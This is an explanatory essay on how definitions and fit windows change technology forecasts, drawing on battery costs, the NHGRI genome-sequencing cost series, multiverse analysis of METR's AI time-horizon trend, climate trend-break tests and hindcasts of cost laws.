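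A ceiling on energy density slows progress well before cells reach it, so the target takes longer to reach. Suppose energy density follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve through the readings of 80 watt-hours per kilogram in 1991 and 250 in 2018. With a ceiling of 1,000, the wait from 250 to 500 is 22 years instead of 16. With a ceiling of 600 it is 34 years, and with a ceiling of 450 cells never reach 500. These ceilings are hypothetical, but all three curves fit the two readings equally well.

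Manufacturers can get past a limit by changing materials. BloombergNEF expects silicon and lithium-metal anodes, new cathodes and solid electrolytes to be among the technologies that lower prices next. Such changes can also raise energy per kilogram, but as with replacements for CMOS chips, the old technology's growth rate is a poor guide to the new one's.

The industry is already switching to LFP, mainly to save money. In 2025, LFP packs averaged $81 per kilowatt-hour, while packs that use nickel, manganese and cobalt (NMC) averaged $128. LFP's share of electric-vehicle batteries rose from nearly half in 2024 to more than 55% in 2025, according to Wissen Research. At those prices, raising LFP's share from 50% to 55% lowers the average price by about 2%, even if neither chemistry gets cheaper. Replacing all the remaining NMC packs would lower it by another fifth, after which switching could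 save nothing more.

Buyers still choose NMC where they need more energy in a given weight or volume. The growing share of LFP can therefore lower the average price while holding back the average energy per kilogram. A forecast of cheap, light batteries that combines the price trend of the whole market with the density trend of the best cells may assume a price and density that no single battery on sale offers.

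A new chemistry can also start out more expensive than the one it might replace. BloombergNEF first included sodium-ion cells in 2026 and found an average price of $80 per kilowatt-hour in China, compared with $58 for LFP cells worldwide. If sodium-ion had lithium-ion's learning rate of 18.9%, its cumulative production would have to double about 1.5 times for its price to reach $58. A young industry can double its cumulative production quickly, so sodium-ion could reach that price in a few years, while LFP becomes cheaper much more slowly because it has far more cumulative production to double.

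## DNA sequencing: what counts as a thousand-dollar genome

Sequencing DNA means finding the order of its chemical bases, which come in four types. A human genome has about 3 billion bases, counting one copy of each chromosome. In the early 2000s, researchers set a goal of sequencing a human genome for $1,000. They met this goal in 2014, met it in 2019 or have not met it yet, depending on what the $1,000 has to pay for.

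### How the institute calculates the cost

The US National Human Genome Research Institute, or NHGRI, tracked what its sequencing centres spent from 2001 to 2022. It publishes the cost per megabase (a million bases) of raw sequence, and uses it to estimate the cost per genome:

cost per genome = cost per megabase × 3,000 × coverage

Sequencing machines read DNA in short overlapping fragments, which software then puts in order. Coverage is the average number of times the machines read each base. Shorter fragments are harder to place, so they need higher coverage.

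Until October 2007, the data are for Sanger sequencing, which reads fragments of 500 to 600 bases. From January 2008, they are for second-generation machines, which read far more fragments at once. NHGRI assumed 6-fold coverage for Sanger sequencing, 10-fold for 454 Life Sciences machines (which read 300 to 400 bases at a time), and 30-fold for Illumina and SOLiD machines (75 to 150 bases).

| Reporting period | Cost per megabase | Coverage | Cost per genome |
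| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2001 | $5,292 | 6 | $95.3 million |
| October 2007 | $397 | 6 | $7.15 million |
| January 2008 | $102 | 10 | $3.06 million |
| April 2008 | $15 | 30 | $1.35 million |
| January 2012 | 9 cents | 30 | $7,666 |
| April 2015 | 5 cents | 30 | $4,211 |
| July 2015 | 1.5 cents | 30 | $1,363 |
| February 2019 | 1.1 cents | 30 | $989 |
| May 2022 | 0.6 cents | 30 | $525 |

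Between October 2007 and April 2008, the cost per megabase fell 26-fold but the cost per genome fell 5-fold, because each genome now required five times as much sequence. Over the whole record, the cost per megabase halved every 1.04 years and the cost per genome halved every 1.18 years.

Most of these values come from Wetterstrand and LoTempio's *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*. A comparison with their costs per megabase shows that, from May 2016 on, their table lists each cost per genome three reporting periods late. It lists $989 under November 2019 instead of February 2019, so using the table's date puts the $1,000 genome nine months too late. The final value, $525, comes from Komadina's *The Evolution of DNA Sequencing Costs*.

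The costs cover labour, administration, utilities, chemicals, overheads, initial data processing and submission to a public database. They also include the purchase price of sequencing machines, spread over three years. They leave out quality control, developing new technology, managing individual projects and most analysis, including comparing a genome with others and interpreting the differences.

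According to Wetterstrand and LoTempio, centres at first reported costs that included developing technology and software, but NHGRI switched to "production only" costs after the start of 2004. The estimated cost per genome fell from $40.2 million in October 2003 to $20.4 million in April 2004, and some of that drop may come from the change in accounting.

For Sanger sequencing, NHGRI counted only bases with at most a 1% chance of error. The newer machines had no common measure of accuracy, so the centres accepted each manufacturer's scores as meeting or exceeding that standard.

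The product being priced also changed. Since 2008, the estimates have assumed that software can align the fragments to an existing human genome, which is easier than assembling a genome without one. Wetterstrand and LoTempio write that the $1,000 genome "is really the $1000 alignment".

Few of the centres' early projects were human genomes, so for years the cost per genome was an estimate for work they rarely did. Each estimate also covers only three months' costs, while a real project may take years. The dog genome, published in 2005 and similar in size to a human one, cost about $30 million, while the estimate for a human-sized genome that October was $13.8 million.

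The size of the gap also depends on the starting milestone. The often-quoted $2.7 billion is total US spending on the Human Genome Project, which also paid for mapping, bioethics research and work on other species. NHGRI estimates that the first draft sequence cost about $300 million worldwide. Reaching $1,000 takes 21.4 halvings from $2.7 billion, 18.2 from $300 million and 16.5 from NHGRI's estimate for September 2001.

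### Three fit windows and their forecasts

During the first window, September 2001 to October 2007, the cost per genome fell 13.3-fold to $7.15 million in 6.1 years, or 0.426 log points a year. Reaching $1,000 requires a further 7,148-fold fall. At the same rate, that takes ln 7,148 / 0.426 = 20.8 years, so the forecast date is August 2028. The table shows the same calculation for the steep fall and for the years after it, always starting from the last cost in the window.

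| Fit window | Fall per year | Time to halve | $1,000 | $100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2001 to October 2007 | 35% | 1.6 years | mid-2028 | early 2034 |
| January 2008 to January 2012 | 78% | 5.6 months | mid-2013 | late 2014 |
| January 2012 to April 2015 | 17% | 3.8 years | early 2023 | mid-2035 |
| January 2012 to May 2022 | 23% | 2.7 years | late 2019 (in hindsight) | late 2028 |

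The cost of sequencing a genome first fell below $1,000 in February 2019. Extrapolating from the Sanger window gives a date nine and a half years too late, while the window covering the steep fall gives one almost six years too early. The slow years up to April 2015 give a date four years too late. Using all the years after 2012 gives a date within a year of the actual one, but that window extends past the date it is supposed to predict.

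No estimate in the record is as low as $100. In January 2015, just after the date forecast from the steep fall, a genome cost $3,970, about 40 times the target. The other three forecast dates are still in the future.

A forecaster could not have predicted the change in 2008 from the Sanger data. A line fitted to all 21 readings gives a halving time of 1.67 years, close to the 1.63 years from the first and last readings alone. Starting in April 2004, after the sudden drop and possible change in accounting, makes the forecast worse, moving the $1,000 date to 2037.

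In May 2007, the founder of 454 Life Sciences estimated that it had cost $1 million to sequence the genome of James Watson, one of the discoverers of DNA's structure, on the company's machines. The institute's figure for the previous month was $9 million. Its centres had been reporting the number and types of their machines since 2005, but the cost series didn't include the newer types until 2008. A forecaster who knew of the company's estimate would have had good reason to doubt that the Sanger trend would continue, but not enough data to replace it.

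Measuring the steep fall in sequencing costs over a short period exaggerated its pace. From January 2008 to January 2010, the cost of a genome halved every four months. Extending that rate gives $1,000 in November 2011 and $100 in December 2012, but a genome still cost $7,743 in October 2011.

The cost also fell unevenly after 2012. It dropped by two-thirds between April and July 2015, when the centres' figures began to reflect Illumina's HiSeq X Ten, a set of machines that ran in parallel with largely unchanged chemistry. Ending the window in October 2015 instead of April moves the forecast for $1,000 from early 2023 to spring 2016, and the forecast for $100 from 2035 to the end of 2020. Progress then slowed again, with the cost halving every 5.3 years from October 2015 to May 2022. That rate puts $100 at about the start of 2035.

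A forecaster who expects such jumps to recur should include one in the window, which gives the late-2028 date. But the whole record has only two large jumps, in 2008 and 2015, too few to estimate how often they happen.

The three periods look more alike when the fall in cost is measured against output instead of time. The cost per megabase fell by 40% for each doubling of the centres' cumulative output in the Sanger years, by 52% during the steep fall and by 41% afterwards. Output grew 35-fold in the six years of the first period, almost 900-fold in the four years of the second and 35-fold in the ten years of the third.

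These learning rates have the same drawbacks as those for batteries. Cheaper sequencing itself raised output, and a forecaster in 2007 would have had to predict the surge in output. The figures also leave out everyone else's production.

### Illumina's $1,000 and Ultima's $100

Illumina claimed the first $1,000 genome in January 2014, when it launched the HiSeq X Ten. The National Human Genome Research Institute estimated the cost of sequencing a genome that month at $4,008, and its estimate did not fall below $1,000 for another five years.

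Part of the delay comes from older machines still in use. A comment on the forum thread *Progress review genome sequencing June 2019* (2019) suggests that NHGRI's figures are an average over all machines in use, so they overstate the cost of adding new capacity. A manufacturer's claim refers only to the newest machine running at full capacity. This difference is consistent with the 18 months between the HiSeq X Ten's launch and the fall in NHGRI's figures.

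The two figures also cover different expenses. Critics pointed out that Illumina had left out overheads such as electricity and that a laboratory first had to spend $10 million on the machines. Complete Genomics' *The Race to Affordable Next-Generation Sequencing Costs* describes the $1,000 as the cost of chemicals alone, a definition that excludes labour, administration, preparing the DNA, analysis, data storage and the machine itself.

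The machine's cost per genome depends on how much a laboratory uses it. If the $10 million price is spread over three years, as in NHGRI's accounts, the machine adds $333 to each genome at 10,000 genomes a year. At 2,000 a year it adds $1,667, which is over $1,000 before any other costs.

The price a company charges is another measure, and it can be above or below cost. Dante Labs, which sells to consumers, offered a genome for $900 in April 2017 and for less than $200 in a sale the next year. According to the forum comment, such sales were probably meant to test demand and reveal little about cost.

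The table shows when a genome first cost $1,000 or less under several definitions. The NHGRI rows show its figures recalculated with the stated change.

| Definition | First at $1,000 or less |
| --- | --- |
| Illumina's claim for its newest machines | January 2014 |
| NHGRI's costs, 6-fold coverage | January 2014 |
| NHGRI's costs, 30-fold coverage, 2001 dollars | October 2015 |
| Dante Labs' price to consumers | April 2017 |
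| NHGRI's costs, 30-fold coverage | February 2019 |
| NHGRI's costs, 30-fold coverage of both copies of each chromosome | May 2021 |
| NHGRI's costs, 90-fold coverage | not by May 2022 |

The choice of coverage alone moves the date of the thousand-dollar genome by more than five years. Six-fold coverage would produce a poor genome on the newer machines, because they read short fragments, which is why coverage was increased to 30-fold. Cancer studies that compare a tumour with healthy tissue can need more than 90-fold coverage. Reading both parents' copies of each chromosome 30 times takes twice as much sequence as the institute assumes, because its 3 billion bases count only one copy.

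Adjusting for inflation to 2001 dollars moves the date of the thousand-dollar genome over three years earlier. Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* notes that the institute's figures are not adjusted for inflation. A genome cost $1,245 in October 2015, but US consumer prices had risen by about a third since 2001, so this was about $930 in 2001 dollars.

Even a 2% tolerance around the $1,000 target would have put the milestone two years earlier, because the institute's figure was $1,015 in February 2017. By that November, the figure had gone back up to $1,844.

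A stricter accuracy standard would have delayed the milestone too. For 2006, NHGRI estimated about $14 million for a high-quality draft and $20–25 million for a finished sequence, which covers more of the genome with fewer errors. At the Sanger-era rate of cost decline, a finished sequence would reach any given cost 10 to 16 months after a draft. The cost series covers drafts, and NHGRI has no comparable series for finished genomes.

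A laboratory can instead sequence only the exome, the 1.5% or so of the genome that codes for proteins. Exome sequencing generally cost less than $1,000 by 2015.

The dates differ more for the $100 genome. Ultima Genomics claimed to have reached that price in May 2022, but NHGRI's last estimate, for the same month, was $525. Extending NHGRI's series puts the milestone in late 2028 or early 2035, depending on the extrapolation, which is six to thirteen years after Ultima's claim.

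### A genome that a doctor can use

The manufacturers' and the institute's figures both exclude medical interpretation. *Next‐Generation Sequencing in Infectious‐Disease Diagnostics*, a review of sequencing costs, cites about $600 for a research genome and $3,400 for a complete clinical test, including interpretation and data storage.

If the whole $3,400 fell by 23% a year, the post-2012 rate, it would reach $1,000 in 4.7 years. But much of the cost is skilled labour, and there is no reason to expect that part to fall with the price of sequencing. If $600 of the $3,400 pays for sequencing, the total would still be $2,800 even if sequencing were free.

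Detailed studies of hospital costs consistently find that a clinical genome still costs well over $1,000. *The cost and cost-effectiveness of whole-exome and whole-genome sequencing*, a systematic review, found estimates of £2,114 to £4,423 for one person's genome, in 2024 pounds. All the studies included the costs of sequencing, computer analysis and clinical interpretation. The range reflects differences between countries, medical uses and the number of samples a laboratory handles.

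Cancer care requires more steps before sequencing. *Implementing whole genome and transcriptome sequencing for cancer patients in routine healthcare* describes a workflow in which staff preserve and slice the tumour, a pathologist marks the part with the most cancer cells, and the laboratory extracts DNA from both the tumour and the patient's blood. The laboratory then sequences both samples on an Illumina NovaSeq X Plus. A cheaper sequencing run does not reduce the cost of the earlier steps.

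### Prices since the institute's series ended

NHGRI's record stops in 2022, and Wetterstrand and LoTempio doubt that any single series will replace it, because laboratories now use too many kinds of machine for too many purposes. Later figures are mostly prices or manufacturers' claims.

As of 2024, Illumina claimed it could sequence a genome for as little as $200, according to Front Line Genomics. The review that gives the $3,400 figure says the $200 price applies to a NovaSeq X run at full capacity, and that such prices usually exclude sample preparation, data storage and interpretation.

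Komadina lists the institute's $525 for 2022 and then Illumina's $200 for a year later, but the two figures are defined differently. The institute's figure includes labour, overheads and older machines, and nobody has published the same kind of estimate for Illumina's. Treating the two as one trend implies a 62% fall in a year and a $100 genome in 2024, but an unknown part of that fall comes from the change in definition.

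*DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (2025) has the same break in comparability. Its prices per base come from price surveys and industry interviews, not laboratories' accounts, and its latest sequencing data points use Ultima's UG 100. A $100 genome at 30-fold coverage is 0.11 cents per megabase, about a fifth of NHGRI's last figure. That ratio can't be used as a growth rate because it compares a claimed price with a measured cost.

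The same source also tracks productivity, in bases per person per day. By its figures, the UG 100 can sequence over 30,000 human genomes a year at 30-fold coverage, and each run takes about an hour of human work to start. At that pace, one machine would take a little over seven years to produce as much sequence as all the institute's centres reported from 2001 to 2022. Output per worker has risen, but the cost per genome also depends on the price of the chemicals and the machine.

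## Varying the definitions systematically

A forecaster who picks one definition at each step gets one date and cannot tell how unusual it is. Social scientists have a similar problem when they turn raw data into a finding. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen et al., 2016) proposes repeating the analysis under every reasonable combination of choices and reporting all the results.

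Their example is a published finding that women's religiosity varies with fertility over the menstrual cycle, in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships. The original researchers had to decide which days counted as fertile, how to predict the next period, who counted as single and whom to exclude. Steegen and colleagues listed alternatives for each decision, mostly from the same researchers' other papers, and got 180 combinations for the first study. They dropped 60 that were inconsistent, such as those that used women's reported cycle length to decide whom to exclude but a computed cycle length to predict the next period.

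The published analysis had a p-value of 0.012, meaning that a result at least this strong would occur 1.2% of the time if there were no real effect. Of the 120 remaining combinations, 7 had a p-value below 0.05, compared with about 6 expected by chance alone.

In *Specification Curve*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) sort the results from lowest to highest and mark the choices that produced each one. They found 1,728 reasonable ways to test a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. The estimates ranged from one death fewer to 12 more, and only 37 of the tests supported the claim with statistical significance.

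An analysis is included only if it fits the theory, is statistically valid and doesn't duplicate another. The last condition rules out forecasts that differ only in their units, because they give the same date and would make the results look more consistent than they are.

### A procedure for forecasts

The same approach works for forecasts, with dates in place of p-values:

1. State the question, then list the defensible starting milestones, targets, metrics, fit windows and curve shapes. Do this before calculating any dates. Simonsohn and colleagues suggest that researchers register their list in advance.
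2. Form every combination and remove the inconsistent ones, such as a gap measured on one scale and a growth rate measured on another.
3. Calculate a date for each remaining combination.
4. Report all the dates, and work out which choice causes most of the spread.

One example is the time from the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 until AI systems can do month-long software tasks.

| Choice | Options |
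| --- | --- |
| Tasks used for the starting horizon | METR's whole suite; private tasks only |
| Success rate | 50%; 80% |
| Target | A contractor's month (167 hours); a maintainer's month (835 contractor hours, using the low ratio of 5) |
| Fit window | Since 2019; since 2023; since 2024 |
| Curve | Constant doubling time; each doubling 10% shorter than the last |

The starting horizon is 12 hours at 50% success and 70 minutes at 80%. On private tasks only, it is 7.2 hours at 50% and 51 minutes at 80%. METR hasn't published separate growth rates for private tasks, so every combination uses the January doubling times for the whole suite.

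Eight of the 48 combinations are excluded because they pair shrinking doubling times with the fit window that starts in 2019. If doubling times have been shrinking since then, the average over the whole period is much longer than the next doubling will take. The other 40 combinations give dates from November 2026 to June 2031, with a median of December 2027. Half of the dates fall between June 2027 and August 2028. METR's usual definitions and the middle growth rate give June 2027, which is earlier than about three-quarters of the other dates.

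### Which choice matters most

The simplest way to compare the choices is to start from one combination and change one thing at a time. Another is to ask how much of the variance in the dates each choice explains across all the combinations. This is a Sobol analysis, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. For a choice X and a wait T, the share is

S = Var(E[T | X]) / Var(T)

The share of the variance that the fit window explains is the variance of the average waits for each window, divided by the variance of all the waits. With constant doubling times, the average wait is 3.7 years for the window starting in 2019, 2.5 for 2023 and 1.7 for 2024. The variance of these three averages is 0.71 and the variance of all the waits is 1.35, so the fit window explains 53% of the variance.

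The table compares the two methods. The middle column starts from the June 2027 date. The last column uses the 24 combinations with constant doubling times, because removing some combinations of curve and window makes the shares harder to interpret.

| Choice | Change from June 2027 | Share of variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fit window | 5 months earlier to 8 months later | 53% |
| 80% success | 14 months later | 28% |
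| Maintainer's month | 10 months later | 14% |
| Private tasks only | 3 months later | 1% |
| Choices acting together | not measured | 4% |

The fit window matters more when the gap is larger, because it changes the growth rate, which scales the time needed to close the whole gap. Changing only the fit window moves the date by 13 months in total, slightly less than changing only the success rate, but this is measured from the June 2027 forecast, which uses the smallest gap on the list. With 80% success and a maintainer's month, a combination that one-at-a-time tests never try, changing the fit window moves the date by 34 months.

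The curve matters too. For the two shorter windows, shrinking doublings bring the date forward by seven months on average.

Knowing which choice matters most helps a forecaster decide what to settle first. In the religiosity study, much of the disagreement came from an ambiguous survey answer about relationships. Steegen and colleagues note that clearer wording would have reduced the 120 combinations to 40. In the AI example, the success rate and the kind of month depend on what the reader wants to know, so the forecaster can ask the reader. Choosing 50% success and a contractor's month leaves 10 dates, from November 2026 to July 2028. The fit window is harder to settle because it depends on whether the causes of progress have changed.

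### Checking the data behind the growth rate

A start-date sweep refits the trend from each possible first date and shows how the forecast changes. Early in their project, Kwa and colleagues had only nine models, from 2023 and 2024, and the trend depended on the start date. The time horizon doubled about every six months over the whole period but every three months among the 2024 models. They judged that no extrapolation from such data would be robust, so they created 66 very short tasks to extend the record back to GPT-2.

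A forecaster can also leave out one observation at a time. Five of METR's January horizons illustrate the effect: GPT-4 (3.5 minutes), GPT-4o (5), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60), GPT-5 (214) and Claude Opus 4.5 (320). A line through their logarithms gives a doubling time of 139 days. Removing GPT-4 shortens this to 91 days, removing GPT-4o lengthens it to 152, and removing any of the others gives 138 to 146. GPT-4 has the largest effect because it is over a year older than the rest, and leaving it out moves the forecast date for month-long tasks six months earlier.

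Bootstrapping estimates how much the result depends on which observations happen to be in the data. The forecaster draws a new sample of the same size from the data, with repeats allowed, and refits the trend to it. After thousands of these rounds, the middle 95% of the results form a 95% interval.

METR's tasks come in families of similar tasks, so resampling them individually would make the confidence interval too narrow. Kwa and colleagues resampled families first, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task. METR now does this separately for each model, which ignores the errors that models share. A forecaster therefore can't simply combine the published intervals into one for the growth rate.

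A bootstrap covers only one set of definitions. A forecaster who also wants to capture uncertainty about the definitions can run a bootstrap for each combination on the list.

### Testing a trend break found in the data

A sweep of definitions makes it easy to find a date when the trend seems to change. Testing that date as if someone had chosen it in advance exaggerates the evidence for a change, as the dispute over a supposed pause in global warming showed.

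The pause was said to have begun after 1998, which was unusually hot because of a strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific. By 2018, the climate literature included more than 200 articles on the subject, according to Risbey and colleagues (2018).

Rahmstorf, Foster and Cahill (2017), in *Global temperature evolution*, examined a claim that warming was significantly slower in 2001–2014 than in 1972–2000. In HadCRUT4, a widely used temperature record, the rate fell from 0.17°C per decade to 0.03°C. If the underlying trend had not changed, the chance of such a low rate would be under 2% for a period picked at random, but people had picked this period because warming was slow.

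To correct for this, Rahmstorf and colleagues simulated 10,000 temperature histories for 1972–2014. Each had the same steady trend as 1972–2000 and random year-to-year variation of the same size. In 31% of them, at least one 14-year period warmed as slowly as 2001–2014 did. The figure was 73% for NASA's record, which covers more of the fast-warming Arctic. Even these figures are too low, because the 14-year length was also chosen after seeing the data.

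The Bonferroni correction, which is simpler, multiplies the p-value by the number of periods someone could have picked. There are 30 possible 14-year periods in 43 years, so a p-value of 2% becomes 60%. This is stricter than necessary because the periods share most of their data, and the simulation accounts for that overlap.

The claimed slowdown had a second problem. Separate lines fitted before and after 2001 don't have to meet, so the fitted temperature can jump in 2001 as well as change slope, and the test must allow for both. Allowing for both raises the p-value for HadCRUT4 to 6%, even without correcting for the choice of period. When Rahmstorf and colleagues made the lines meet, none of the five records they used gave even 80% confidence in a change in slope.

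These tests used periods starting in 2000 and 2001. An earlier study that Rahmstorf and colleagues describe compared all the 15-year trends between 1970 and 2014, including the one starting in 1998. The most unusual trend was the fast warming of 1992–2006, and the supposed pause did not stand out.

The more recent dispute is over whether warming is speeding up. In *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024) looked for changes in trend in four records covering 1850–2023. They also calculated how large a change would have to be to be detectable, according to Lancaster University's *Global warming is happening, but not statistically ‘surging,’ new study finds*.

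In March 2026, Foster and Rahmstorf reported a significant acceleration in global warming. They used the same statistical method as Beaulieu but first removed the natural influences of El Niño, volcanoes and the Sun on temperature, according to Carbon Brief's *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, study says*. In *How robust is our accelerometer?*, Lenssen (2026) points out that the acceleration is still not detectable in the unadjusted temperatures. He considers the methods generally sound but notes that the tests ignore uncertainty in the adjustment.

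The forecast depends heavily on the assumed warming rate. In a comment on Lenssen's article, Foster writes that warming at 0.24°C per decade would pass 2°C around 2050. This implies a gap of just under 0.6°C as of early 2026. Crossing it would take 19 years at 0.30°C per decade, the highest estimate he mentions, and 29 years at 0.20°C per decade, roughly the earlier rate.

The apparent acceleration in AI time horizons since 2024 needs the same care. Kwa and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 lay above the long-run trend with a p-value of 0.006, but they might have remarked on any of their 12 leading models that lay equally far above it. If the trend had not changed and the models' errors were independent, the chance of at least one of the 12 lying that far above it would be 1 − 0.994^12, or 7%.

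They recommend formally testing for a change in slope if the faster growth continues. A forecaster could simulate many series with a constant doubling time, search each for its largest break, and count how often that break is at least as large as the one in the real data. Without this step, the search can find breaks that aren't there, as Ho and colleagues' method often did in simulations.

### The sensitivity analysis in METR's 2025 paper

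Kwa and colleagues tested their forecast for month-long tasks by making 10,000 random changes for each source of error they considered. They resampled the tasks, the attempts and the models. They also multiplied each task's length by a random factor, based on how much people's times varied, and tried 10 combinations of settings for fitting the curves.

The 80% interval around the central estimate of mid-2029 was about two years wide. The paper's introduction gives the interval as mid-2028 to mid-2031, while its discussion gives mid-2028 to mid-2030. Only the range in the discussion matches the stated width.

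Fitting only the 2024–2025 models brought the forecast forward by about two years, with half the probability in 2027 or even late 2026. That shift is about as large as the width of the whole interval. Kwa and colleagues have little confidence in the shorter window because it contains only seven leading models.

Kwa and colleagues also changed other definitions, for example by removing the eight-hour research problems or using the best or worst human time for each task, and found that the results mostly held. Giving partial credit for unfinished work did make a clear difference. It raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon from about one hour to nearly two, almost the doubling that takes seven months at the paper's rate. They think this scoring overstates what recent models can do, because getting an average score of one half is easier on most tasks than matching human performance half the time.

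### METR's March 2026 note

By March 2026, the best models could do most of METR's tasks, which made their horizons more sensitive to the method of analysis. In a note that month, METR tried 11 alternatives to its usual success curve. One gave all models the same slope, and another capped success at 99.5% to allow for occasional failures on easy tasks. Others, such as a rolling average over tasks of similar length, used no formula.

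For Opus 4.6, reasonable methods gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5. At the post-2023 doubling time of 130.8 days, growth by that factor (log₂ 1.5, or 0.58 doublings) takes about 77 days. The 80% horizons differed by a factor of two, which is one doubling, or 131 days.

METR also estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of the true task length, and 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest probably rank there partly because their lengths were overestimated, which would make the best models' estimated horizons too long.

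One way to correct for this is to cap every task at eight hours. Another is SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), which adds more noise to the task lengths, measures how the horizon changes, and extrapolates backwards to no noise. SIMEX reduces the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR considers this estimate very uncertain and can't rule out a reduction anywhere between zero and 60%, which corresponds to a delay of up to 173 days.

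The table converts these changes into delays at a fixed growth rate of one doubling every 130.8 days. The last row shows the effect of changing the fit window for month-long tasks.

| Change | Horizon of Opus 4.6 | Effect on the date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks capped at 8 hours | 10.2–10.8 hours | 20–31 days later |
| Different success curve | 1.5-fold range | up to 77 days |
| SIMEX correction | 7.6 hours | 85 days later |
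| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours | 97 days later |
| Private tasks and SIMEX | 5.3 hours | 153 days later |
| Different sample of tasks | 6–24 hours | 131 days either way |
| Fit window since 2019 instead of 2024 | unchanged | 410 days later |

The fit window has over five times the effect of the success curve, but this comparison is somewhat unfair because a different curve would also change the growth rate. METR gives no new doubling times in its note, but says that other models' horizons generally change less than that of Opus 4.6. If the latest horizon were divided by 1.5 and GPT-4's stayed the same, adjusting the growth rate from these two readings alone would lengthen the doubling time by about 8% and raise the delay from 77 days to about 124. The fit window would still have more than three times the effect.

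METR's results also show why the choices need testing together. Giving all models the same slope lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 30%, to about 8.4 hours. SIMEX lowers the usual estimate by 36%. If the two effects were independent, making both changes would give 5.3 hours, but METR got 7.85 hours. SIMEX makes little difference once all models share a slope, so multiplying the separate effects overstates the combined reduction.

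METR compared the curves by cross-validation, removing one family of tasks at a time, refitting each curve to the rest, and predicting success on the missing family. Leaving out single tasks would have made the test too easy because similar tasks would have stayed in the data. The curve with a shared slope predicted best, although several others were close. This is a reason to give that curve's 8.4-hour estimate more weight, but the test can't show which curve is best for month-long tasks, because METR has no tasks that long.

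METR concludes that task selection adds more uncertainty than any of these choices, and that reasonable choices generally leave the horizon within its published interval. That interval describes a model's present horizon, so it doesn't cover the choice of fit window.

### Limits of the method

The analyst still chooses which analyses go on the list, and Simonsohn and colleagues accept that competent researchers will disagree about that choice. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* (2025) warns that an analyst can selectively add or leave out options, and proposes asking a larger group to draw up the list.

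A single option can change which choice accounts for the largest share of the variance. In the AI example, removing the fit window that starts in 2019 lowers the fit window's share from 53% to 30%, and the success rate becomes the largest source, at 43%.

The combinations aren't equally likely either, so the share of dates before 2028 is not the probability that the milestone will arrive by then. In the example, only eight of the 40 dates use the window since 2019, while the other two windows have 16 each. The inconsistent combinations all involved the longest window, so this imbalance isn't evidence of which window is best. Giving the three windows equal weight moves the median from December 2027 to March 2028. A forecaster who wants a probability has to choose weights and justify them.

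Agreement among the dates also does not show that the trend will continue, because every combination extends the same past data. In 2007, fits to sequencing costs with different start dates all predicted the thousand-dollar genome in 2028 or later, but by the same measure it arrived in 2019.

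## Testing forecasts against past data

A multiverse analysis shows how much a forecast depends on its definitions, but not whether the forecasting method has worked before. Forecasters test that with a *hindcast*, a forecast made using only data up to some past date and then scored against what happened next. The procedure has five steps.

1. Write down the metric, the target, the curve, the rule for choosing the fit window and the way of scoring errors.
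2. Pick a past date and set aside everything published after it, including later corrections to earlier data.
3. Fit the trend to what remains and forecast each later year.
4. Compare the forecasts with what happened.
5. Move the starting date forward by a year and repeat until the data run out.

The test is worth little if the fit window, metric and target are chosen after the outcome is known. A fit window chosen in hindsight can include the years it is supposed to predict, as it did in the forecast that dated the thousand-dollar genome to within a year. Changing the metric or target afterwards is just as misleading, since almost any forecast came true under some definition.

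Researchers who test forecasts against past data usually measure the error as the logarithm of the forecast value minus the logarithm of the actual value. Dividing this error by the growth rate converts it into an error in the date.

### Six laws and 62 technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) used hindcasts to compare six formulas for predicting the costs of 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. Under the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Under Wright's law, it falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, as in the learning rates for batteries. Goddard's law uses annual production instead. The other three formulas were Wright's law with a one-year lag, a combination of Wright's and Goddard's laws, and Nordhaus's combination of Wright's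 and Moore's laws.

Nordhaus's formula fitted the known data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it. This is the usual sign of overfitting, in which a formula with more parameters fits random variation in past data. Of the remaining formulas, Wright's law forecast best, closely followed by Moore's law. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws, so the likely error depends more on the technology than on the law used.

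Wright's and Moore's laws performed alike because cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. With exponential growth, a fixed percentage fall in cost per doubling of cumulative production is also a fixed percentage fall per year. The data therefore can't show which law would do better if production suddenly sped up. The comparison also somewhat favors Wright's law, which forecasts cost at a given level of production, because a real forecast would have to predict production too. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) likewise treats later production as known in its own hindcasts.

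Errors grew faster the further ahead the forecasts went. The square root of the logarithmic error rose linearly by about 0.025 for each year ahead. The paper's forecast for solar electricity used data ending in 2009, and its expected error was a factor of two in 2020 and about five in 2030.

Extrapolating even a rough trend can be more accurate than other forecasting methods. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, collected 2,905 projections of solar system costs for 2010–2020 from the models that inform climate policy. The projected declines averaged 2.6% a year, and all were below 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year. After ten years, the average projection was too high by a factor of 3.9. A projection that extended solar's long-run decline of roughly 10% a year would have been too high by a factor of 1.8.

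### Why errors grow with distance

The hindcasts by Nagy and colleagues extended a line fitted to the past, so a technology that had strayed from its line got a forecast that began with a jump. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, started from the latest cost instead, which was more accurate on average, especially over short distances. They treated the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

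y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

The drift μ is the average yearly change, and n(t) is the random shock in year t, with standard deviation K. The shocks accumulate, so cost does not tend to return to the trend line after a good year.

A forecaster who looks τ years ahead doesn't know μ and has to use the average of the last m yearly changes, μ̂. The forecast is y + μ̂τ, and its error is

τ(μ − μ̂) + the sum of the next τ shocks

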